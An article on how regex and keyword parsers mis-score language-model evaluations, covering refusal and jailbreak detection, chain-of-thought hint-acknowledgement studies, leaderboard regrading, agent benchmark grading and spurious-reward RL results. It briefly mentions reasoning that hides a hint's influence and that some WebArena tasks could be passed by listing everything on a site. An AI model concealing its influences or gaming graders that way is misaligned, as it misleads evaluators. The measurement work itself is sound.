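Phrase matching can also count a response as a successful jailbreak when it neither refuses nor contains anything useful. Many responses are like this because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate 1,361 responses from 0 to 1, where 1 meant fully jailbroken. Phrase matching scored the responses 0.484 too high on average. It also tended to rank the study's 17 jailbreak methods in the opposite order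 to the human ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Souly and colleagues built an evaluator that uses a language model to score how specific and convincing a response is, and its scores were 0.012 too high on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that this evaluator agreed with human labels on 89.5% of responses in one dataset and 93.0% in another.

### How well do keyword lists agree with people?

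Recent comparisons have produced very different results. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to XSTest prompts, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a model trained to classify responses. The comparison used only responses on which the annotators agreed, which are presumably easier to classify.

The worst results come from ordinary training data. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled 4.2 million examples by running a language model over each one five times, and checked the method against 450 human labels. They then tested a list of thirteen refusal phrases that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for scoring jailbreaks. The list had a precision of 12.6% and a recall of 6.3% on the examples where all five runs agreed.

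The low precision is partly because non-compliance was rare. The five runs agreed on a refusal or other failure to comply in only 1.28% of the examples. Phrases like "I cannot" also turn up in normal answers, so the list wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the examples in which the model had complied. That rate is low, but it still produced about seven false positives for every correct detection. The low recall is largely because non-compliance was defined broadly. Glass and Miron counted any response that didn't deliver what the user had asked for, including one that correctly pointed out that a passage didn't contain the answer. They acknowledge that a list of refusal phrases was not meant to find such responses.

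Lists can work well when researchers write them for one narrow task. *RULE* (2025), a study of training models to decline questions about material they are supposed to have unlearned, reports that its regex agreed with human labels in over 95% of sampled cases. Its patterns target a small family of phrases, such as "I don't have that information". *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports four false positives in 4,500 records from an audit of a keyword detector on questions that have no valid answer. The keywords included "undefined" and "no solution", which suit mathematics but would not work in general conversation. The false positive count also doesn't measure how many refusals the detector missed.

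Outside such settings, refusals vary too much for a short list. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about half of the models it tested hardly ever apologised when they refused, and that 10% of refusals were only implicit. A longer list would catch more refusals but, like looser answer patterns, would also produce more false matches. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes "no," and "no." at the start of a response, but a model might also begin its answer to a yes-or-no question that way. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", which would match "I don't see any errors in your code", though people reviewed the responses in that study as a second step.

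### Errors that fall on one model or group

A keyword list misses a larger share of some models' refusals than others', which distorts comparisons between models. Röttger and colleagues labelled responses to unsafe prompts by hand and found full or partial refusals in 99.5% of GPT-4's responses and 96.5% of those from a Mistral model with added safety instructions. Their phrase list detected refusals in 96% and 67%, which widened the gap between the two models from 3 percentage points to 29.

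A single character can cause this kind of error. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models what action to take in situations such as housing assistance and caregiving, and varied whether the person concerned was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused, on 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Twenty of the refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, were written with a curly apostrophe, but the original pattern for "I can't" contained a straight one. Without a step that converted the apostrophes, the researchers would have counted 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of 1.15, and missed most of the disparity.

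In the same study, a program detected behaviour that wasn't there. Kashif and colleagues ran HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words, on the 154 refusals from two datasets, and it flagged every one because the program had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and the lexicon contained "can". Without that entry, it flagged 20.6% of the refusals in one dataset and 25.3% in the other.

The faulty entry also made the lexicon look more useful than it was. When refusals were discarded, as is standard practice before measuring bias, HurtLex scored responses about North Koreans in the housing and caregiving dataset at 0.92 times the level of those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio rose to 1.50, as if the lexicon had detected the model's unequal treatment of the two groups. Removing "can" from the lexicon, with refusals still included, lowered the ratio to 0.97.

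Models used in place of keywords can also mislabel responses. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a regex followed by a small model judge to find refusals in the output of 26 models. A further check, validated with human annotators, suggested that 36.5% of the responses the judge had labelled refusals were probably not refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen combination of evaluators judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It notes that people also find such responses hard to label, which limits how closely any grader can match human labels.

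### Does the reasoning mention a hint?

Researchers also use keyword detectors to study whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They add a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it, and select the cases where the model switches to that option. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods of detecting whether a model acknowledged a hint to the same 10,276 cases from 12 open models. The first used 38 regex patterns. The second used the same patterns, then asked three model judges about any case without a match. The third asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgement.

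| Method | All hints | Expert's opinion | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 74.4% | 96.8% | 59.8% |
| Patterns, then three judges | 82.6% | 97.3% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

The biggest disagreement concerns hints that cite an expert. *Lie to Me* (2026), which uses the same combination of patterns and judges, lists its patterns for these hints. A single match counts as an acknowledgement, and one of the patterns is just "stanford professor". If a model writes "The user says a Stanford professor chose B, but let me work it out myself" and then arrives at B, the response counts as an acknowledgement, although the model has presented its answer as independent. In 883 cases with this kind of hint, the combined method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in two cases.

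The three extra judges could not correct such matches, because they received only the cases that the patterns had missed. Their verdicts could only raise the total. When hints were placed in metadata (information attached to the question), Sonnet instead found more acknowledgements than the combined method, perhaps because models described the metadata in words that the patterns didn't cover. Only Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 297 cases, and only the combined method found one in 151.

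Young didn't compare the methods with human labels and doesn't claim that any of them is correct. The patterns tested whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on it. A study could reasonably measure either, but a single mention is weak evidence of dependence.

Some keyword lists are so broad that a match doesn't show that the response even mentions a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts "consistent" as acknowledging one kind of hint and "source" as acknowledging another, but a physics answer could contain both words ("consistent with a constant voltage source") without referring to a hint. The paper calls keyword matching a conservative proxy because it misses paraphrases such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable", but the method can also overcount when the keywords are this common.

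Negation causes errors in detecting behaviour, as it does in extracting answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint to reject it. The detector in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, includes patterns for sentences in which the hint "was ignored" or "not used", but a programmer can't anticipate every way of dismissing a hint.

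*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a model judge for this reason and compared its judgements with human annotations. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had 80% accuracy but only 36% precision, so the annotators disagreed with nearly two-thirds of the acknowledgements it reported. On the same cases, GPT-4o had 87% accuracy and 80% precision. Its false positive rate was 1%, compared with 9% for gpt-oss-20b.

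## How far do parser errors move scores and rankings?

Parser errors change a ranking when they cost one model more than another. The formula from the first section, with *a* for a model's true accuracy, shows how this happens:

recorded accuracy = *a* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Suppose one parser grades two models. Model A varies its answer format, so the parser misses 15% of its correct answers. Model B nearly always uses the expected format, so the parser misses only 2%.

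| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| FNR | 15% | 2% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| Correct responses accepted | 68.0% of all responses | 70.6% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Recorded accuracy | 68.2% | 70.8% |

Model A is eight points better but scores 2.6 points lower. It ranks below the other model once its false negative rate passes about 11.7%. Adding questions to the benchmark wouldn't correct the ranking, because each model's score would converge to the same wrong value as before. The usual margin of error would still shrink, because it reflects only the number of questions.

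Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards:

*a* = (recorded accuracy − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

For model A this gives (0.682 − 0.01) / 0.84, or 80%, and for model B it gives 72%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores that a language model assigns, with error rates estimated from a labelled sample of responses. The same algebra applies when a regex assigns the scores.

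The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If an evaluator used the average FNR of 8.5% for both, the corrected scores would be 74.3% for A and 77.2% for B, which is still the wrong order. Correcting with shared error rates cannot change a ranking, because it rescales and shifts every score in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing rates across models assumes the grader errs equally on all of them. Parsers often err more on some models than on others, as the recall figures for stronger and weaker models showed.

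According to the same paper, the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With an FNR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, the denominator is 0.3, so an error of one point in the recorded score becomes more than three points in the corrected score. Uncertainty about the error rates adds to the instability. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), automatic scoring gave a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correcting each condition with its own error rates cut the difference to 3.2 points. But those rates came from only 48 labelled responses per condition, and the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the correction could not establish which condition had the higher rate.

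### One leaderboard, corrected repeatedly

After changing its mathematics parser, Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard on its 1,324 hard problems. The old parser's errors had affected models unevenly, which distorted the ranking. With the new parser, the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, or 4.66 points.

Some model families gained far more than that. With the new parser, Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. If false positives were rare, the old parser had been missing more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and nearly two-thirds of the DeepSeek models'. Hugging Face had first noticed the problem because Qwen models scored much lower than their developers had reported. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, where some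 models gained almost 90 points. Hugging Face attributes this to answers written as sets or matrices, which the old parser handled badly.

The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combines mathematics with other tasks, the top four did not change, but many models rose by 200 places or more. In a list of thousands of models, many presumably with similar scores, gaining a few points can move a model up many places.

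Hugging Face compared the new parser with the old one, not with human labels, so some of the gain could be new false positives. That share is probably small, because Math-Verify's precision on mathematics was about 99% or higher in tests by Huang and colleagues.

The leaderboard had already removed one benchmark, DROP, because of scoring errors. In DROP, models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. The main metric measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models scored below 10, including models that did well on the other benchmarks.

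One cause was a normalisation bug. The program rewrote the reference answer `10` as `10.0`, but rewrote a number in the response only if an ordinary space followed it. A `10` followed by a line break therefore stayed `10` and did not match `10.0`.

The larger problem was that the program stopped the model at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got credit for a decimal answer. The rule also let other answers run too long. Better models tended to imitate the layout of the prompt, so after answering they went on to make up the next passage until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their overlap with the reference, so high-quality models that wrote long answers scored worse than weaker ones.

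Hugging Face tried cutting the saved responses at the first line break instead, and the DROP scores then agreed well with the models' other results. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and more than half of the examples needed to be run again. The leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of processor time, so Hugging Face removed DROP. The evaluation code had closely followed the benchmark's official version, so other users of that version could have had the same problem.

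GSM8K had a similar fault. The program cut responses off at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

### The same responses, scored twice

Regrading saved responses with a different parser isolates the parser's effect on scores, because nothing else changes. In Verma's test on GSM8K, one model's score varied by 35.8 points across three extraction rules. Other studies have found larger gaps.

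Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama to classify security log entries and tested it on 50 entries. Their strict parser looked for a field called `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser was case-insensitive but required the underscore, so it found no threat labels and recorded 0% accuracy. A looser parser scored the same outputs at 76%. Both parsers could read the one-word "Severity" field, and both measured severity accuracy at 58%.

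The severity result is a useful control because it shows that the strict parser could read the outputs when the field name matched. But the field name may not explain all 76 points, since the looser parser also merged detailed labels into broad categories before comparing them, which probably recovered some answers. With 50 entries, the 95% confidence interval around 76% runs from roughly 63% to 86%. It is also unclear why the original system's developers had reported 68%, since Garware and Zisad say their strict parser follows the original one. Either the two parsers differed or the retrained model formatted its answers differently.

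The strict parser would still have led to a bad decision. Claude Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 88% with the looser parser. Comparing that score with the small model's strict score would have suggested a gap of 88 points instead of 12.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* compared extraction rules on five open reasoning models. Its GSM8K results for three of them show how a rule can reverse the order:

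| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule from the evaluation harness | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Flexible rule from the evaluation harness | 33.3% | 19.3% | 85.1% |
| Longer list of answer phrases | 89.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

With the flexible rule, the DeepSeek model leads Qwen3-32B by 52 points. With the longer list of phrases, it trails by six. (The study also tried a rule that gave Qwen3-32B 93.5%, but that rule came with a different prompt, so the responses weren't the same.)

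Answer Regeneration, the paper's own method, gives the model its question and its earlier response, adds "Answer:", and lets it state the answer briefly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, whereas the best extraction rule for each had put the 14-billion-parameter model first. The paper treats the new order as a sign that the method works, but this relies on the expectation that larger models are better, which is usually true but wasn't measured independently here. Better evidence is that people who read 300 responses on which regeneration and the rules disagreed agreed with the regenerated answer much more often. A risk of the extra step is that a model can regenerate an answer that differs from the one it originally gave.

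### Which models gain and lose places?

A model can lose many points and still rise in a ranking if its competitors lose more. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues calculated how regex-based scoring changed models' accuracy and their rank among the 36 tested. The rank changes are averages over several tasks, so they aren't whole numbers.

| Model | Task | Change in accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
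| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 points | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | Questions about a passage | −18.4 | up 6.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Questions about a passage | −29.7 | down 7.2 |

Gemma-3 4B rose six places even though its score was almost exactly right. On passage questions, where nearly every model lost heavily, Llama-3 70B rose about six places despite losing 18.4 points.

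Qwen-3 32B fell nearly 18 places on multiple-choice questions and lost 23.8 points. Parse failures account for only half a point of that loss. The parser extracted something from almost every response, but the extracted text often didn't match the reference. Model size doesn't explain the loss either, since the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family lost only 3.2 points.

Lenient fallbacks can favour models that ignore instructions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, describes this mistake in its own leaderboard. The scoring program read boxed answers strictly but used looser pattern matching on responses without a box. One model that boxed 6% of its answers and another that boxed 32% ranked two and six places, respectively, above a model that boxed 95%. Those positions don't prove that the order was wrong, but the leaderboard had effectively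 graded the models by different rules. Its published scores now use only boxed answers, and it lists parse rates beside them.

Some tasks may have no single true ranking for a better parser to recover. *RankShift* (2026) studied models that convert page images into text. Changing the format of the reference text used for scoring moved GLMOCR from 2nd place to 13th and RolmOCR from 14th to 5th. Each model ranked higher when the reference format was closer to its own output, and both formats are reasonable choices. *RankShift* recommends publishing a range of scores for such tasks instead of a single ranking.

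### When does the parser matter little?

The errors are smaller when models follow a clear format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* had people extract the intended answers from 1,000 multiple-choice responses from eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, then compared these answers with the ones extracted by 18 regex patterns. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100.

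| Prompt | Regex and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed an answer format | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Gave worked examples | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Gave no format instruction | 90.7 | 98.2 |
| Asked for reasoning first | 84.3 | 97.0 |

When the prompt prescribed an answer format, the patterns were almost as reliable as a second person. But the format instruction also lowered the models' accuracy by 1.7 points overall and by 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions, as scored with a model trained to extract answers. Evaluators may therefore have to choose between a prompt that makes answers easy to parse and one that gets the best performance from the model.

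*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) found that replacing the parser barely changed most models' scores on a test of security-flaw detection. The tested models examined pieces of code and gave a verdict on a separate line. When three other language models read the complete responses and extracted the verdicts instead, a tested model's score changed by a median of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three output formats were exceptions, with changes of 0.03 to 0.10. The three models that extracted verdicts also sometimes disagreed with one another. One of them lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064, so a difference between a parser's result and a language model's doesn't always mean the parser was wrong.

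Parser errors can also make models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. Researchers have often reported that rephrasing a prompt changes scores and can reverse rankings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared the usual scoring methods with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

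Those numbers come from multiple-choice questions, where the study's usual method compared option probabilities and parsed no text, so they don't measure regex errors. Two of the other benchmarks compared written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and scores word overlap, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87 under the judge. On MATH, where the program normalised expressions and compared them symbolically, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods, so a careful parser was already as stable as the judge.

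The prompt still affected individual questions. When people graded a sample of the responses, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions. The total score barely moves because gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out.

### Dropping the responses that don't parse

Evaluators who drop unparsed responses, instead of marking them wrong, can introduce a bias in the other direction. If they drop a share *d* of all responses, the accuracy they report is too high by

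*d* × (accuracy of kept responses − accuracy of dropped responses).

Dropping responses that the parser can't read biases the score unless those responses are as accurate as the rest. They are probably less accurate, because models often break the required format when their reasoning goes wrong or they reach the output length limit.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the confidence of 80 models matched their accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The study dropped every response from which it could not extract an answer or a confidence level. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 (roughly 42%) for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model.

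The study doesn't give the accuracy of the dropped responses, but an invented example shows how much they could affect a score. If 60% of the kept responses and 30% of the dropped ones are correct, losing 17% of responses makes the score 5.1 points too high, and losing 42% makes it 12.6 points too high. A weak model with poor formatting gains the most. If nothing is known about the dropped responses, a score of 60% with 17% missing could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 49.8%, if they are all wrong, to 66.8%, if they are all right.

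Tao and colleagues took random samples of GPT-4.1-mini's responses, balanced by subject, and found that their calibration measures were stable if they kept at least half. But random sampling doesn't test the effect of losing a particular kind of response, such as those that break the instructions, which they note are often wrong.

This may explain one of the paper's accuracy figures. Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 91.5%, above DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model at 84.6% and GPT-4.1 at 79.1%. Tao and colleagues mention that reasoning models often reached the length limit before giving an answer. If Phi-4-reasoning did so mainly on hard questions, dropping those responses would have made its test easier.

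Papers still differ in how they treat outputs that their parsers can't read. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as graders, excludes unreadable scores and reports the failure rate separately. Models with fewer than a billion parameters cause most of the failures, so the exclusions help the weakest models most. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also excludes runs without an extractable answer. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark about data that change over time, gives zero for any part of an answer that it can't extract. This avoids rewarding incomplete answers, but it counts every parse failure as a mistake by the model.

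### Frontier models and agents

These errors persist with more capable models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested frontier models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Its scorer matches answers to references by position, so if one line is missing, it can mark later correct answers wrong. Simple repairs, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores for runs that were already well formatted did not change. In the accompanying contest, 34 teams used regexes to extract answers. None of the top six teams had their models write out reasoning in the scored runs, partly because it made the answers harder to extract.

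Agent benchmarks can have similar problems, because many of them compare an agent's final answer with a stored one. Anthropic reported in a January 2026 article that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, a research-reproduction test, rose from 42% to 95%. It attributes the rise to corrected grading and a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent.

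*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's organisers, attributes most of the rise in Opus 4.5's score to a change of scaffold, which took it from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the grading then took it to 95%. The organisers accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

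Some of these errors came from the tolerance for numerical answers. The organisers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the variation between their runs. This worked when the results varied, but when all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width and a tiny rounding difference was enough to fail. In one example from Anthropic, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks were vague enough to allow more than one valid interpretation.

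The organisers say they hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when they built the benchmark. An agent that can't finish a task never reaches the step where rounding matters. As agents improve, grading errors also make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Eight of Opus 4.5's ten failures with the new scaffold were grading errors.

The corrected score isn't directly comparable with the others on the leaderboard, because Princeton HAL lists a manually validated result only for Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold has 62.22%, and some of its failures may be grading errors too. Unless someone checks Sonnet's answers as well, the fairest comparison between the two is 78% against 62%.

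Anthropic also describes a grading error that penalised models for following instructions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some tasks in its own benchmark asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that stopped at the target failed and models that ignored it did better.

Audits of other agent benchmarks have found more answers wrongly marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 23 failures on WebArena, a test of web browsing, and judged that the agent had succeeded in five of them, or 21.7%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 42%. The effect of these errors on a score depends on how many tasks the agent fails. If 21.7% of failures are wrong, correcting them would raise a recorded score of 50% to about 61%, but a score of 90% to only about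 92%.

Even a high rate of matching errors may change few final results. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) analysed 660 mismatched columns in an agent's data tables and attributed 33.0% of the mismatches to the benchmark, most often to its rigid evaluation scripts. However, only 12 of the 81 failed tasks had benchmark errors alone. In the others, the agent had made at least one mistake. Correct work by the newest models still fails some tests. The experts who wrote the tasks for *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reviewed three attempts at each one by GPT-6 Astra and found correct results that the benchmark's graders had rejected.

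All of these audits looked mainly at failures, so they could raise a score but not lower it. Checking the passes might reveal wrong answers that were marked correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some WebArena tasks only check whether the answer contains the reference text, so an agent could pass them by listing everything on the website.

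## Does a higher score after training show more ability or better formatting?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without making more of its answers correct. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example from the ARC-Challenge science questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model (one that has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions), ended a response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained further with reinforcement learning ended with `Anna's average speed is \boxed{B}`. Both answers are correct, but a parser that accepts only boxed answers credits just the second.

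When a program marks unparsed responses wrong, the score is the product of two numbers:

score = *p* × *c*,

where *p* is the share of responses parsed and *c* is the accuracy among those. Suppose that before training the program can parse 70% of a model's responses, and 80% of those are correct. The score is 56%. After training it can parse 98%, and again 80% of those are correct, so the score is 78.4%. The model has gained 22.4 points with no change in accuracy among parsed answers. If both numbers change, the gain is

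(*p₁* − *p₀*) × *c₀* + *p₁* × (*c₁* − *c₀*),

and the first term is the part that comes from parsing more responses.

*c* may not match the model's ability, because the parsed responses aren't a random sample. Suppose the example describes 1,000 questions, and the 300 responses that the program couldn't parse before training were mostly to hard questions, with only 120 of them correct. The model then had 680 correct answers before training, 560 parsed and 120 missed. After training it has at least 784. Its true accuracy therefore rose by at least 10.4 points although *c* stayed at 80%, and formatting accounts for at most 12 points of the 22.4-point rise in the score.

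The opposite error is also possible. If training had changed only the format, the same 680 correct answers would be among 980 parsed responses, so *c* would fall to about 69% and the model would seem to have got worse at mathematics.

### Were the base models scored too low?

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model well below the one published by its developers or in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models under a single procedure. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had scored elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the prompts, parsers, sampling settings and limits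 on response length had lowered the untrained models' scores.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) was one of the seven papers. The table compares its starting scores on MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH, with the standardised scores. The last column gives the standardised scores of models that other groups trained from the same starting points by reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Shao and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues | After training, standardised |
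|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 76.5% to 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% | 77.9% to 83.9% |

Prompting probably explains part of the difference. Shao and colleagues used a system prompt to ask the two Math models for a boxed answer, but gave no instruction to Qwen2.5-7B, which has the largest gap. Even a standardised score can be too low. In the same evaluation, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%, and at least some of that gap probably came from formatting.

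Commenting on a forum version of the critique, one reader objected that the critics had compared base scores from one evaluation with trained scores from another. A better evaluation might raise both scores by 15 points and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that regrading every model in the same way would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers' evidence was insufficient, which does not mean their claims were false.

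Hochlehnert and colleagues graded base and trained models by the same standard, which partly addresses the objection that higher scores only reflect better formatting. Training still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 12 to 15 points. That gain was statistically significant, but only about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported for training with correct rewards. Most models made by further training DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which already scored well, showed no significant gain.

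*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, addressed differing baselines. The team had tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without any training, under five prompts, one of which put "lorem ipsum" placeholder text before the question. The last column below is the score divided by the share of responses parsed, assuming the grader never credited a response it couldn't parse.

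| Prompt | Score | Parsed | Accuracy among parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

The Latin placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. By the formula above, only about three of those points come from parsing more responses. The rest come from higher accuracy among parsed answers, but the placeholder text can't have taught the model any mathematics. A prompt or a round of training can raise a score by bringing out an ability the model already had, which is neither better formatting nor new ability.

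Shao and colleagues also trained the model under each prompt. Runs with the first three prompts ended at similar scores, which they present as evidence that their results don't depend on the prompt. The similar scores also support the critics' point about the size of the gain, because a run that starts from 63.2% gains about 14 points less than one that starts from 49.4% if both end at the same score.

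### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* drew attention because its rewards needed to have nothing to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps under different rules for giving a reward of 1, starting each time from 49.4%:

| The model got a reward for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer it had given most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
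| A correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any box with something in it | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models barely improved under the same random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and some got worse, although correct rewards did help OLMo2. Shao and colleagues warned against testing training methods only on Qwen models, as many papers had done. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they added that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvement".

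The paper's explanation for the higher scores starts with the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but doing the same with two Llama models lowered their scores by more than 20 points.

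Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards encouraged code because of how the training method, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. However, GRPO also clips its updates, so a reward stops having any further effect once a token's probability has moved by more than a fifth of its earlier value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain, though a few runs still improved by chance.

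Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO came to favour the action that was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains and suggests the model's strength does instead. A stronger model writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards do it less harm.

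Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question and solved it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traced the internal workings of Qwen2.5 models and reports that training with spurious rewards activates a shortcut for retrieving memorised solutions. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a 30-question competition exam, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's release, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions were less like what the model had learned.

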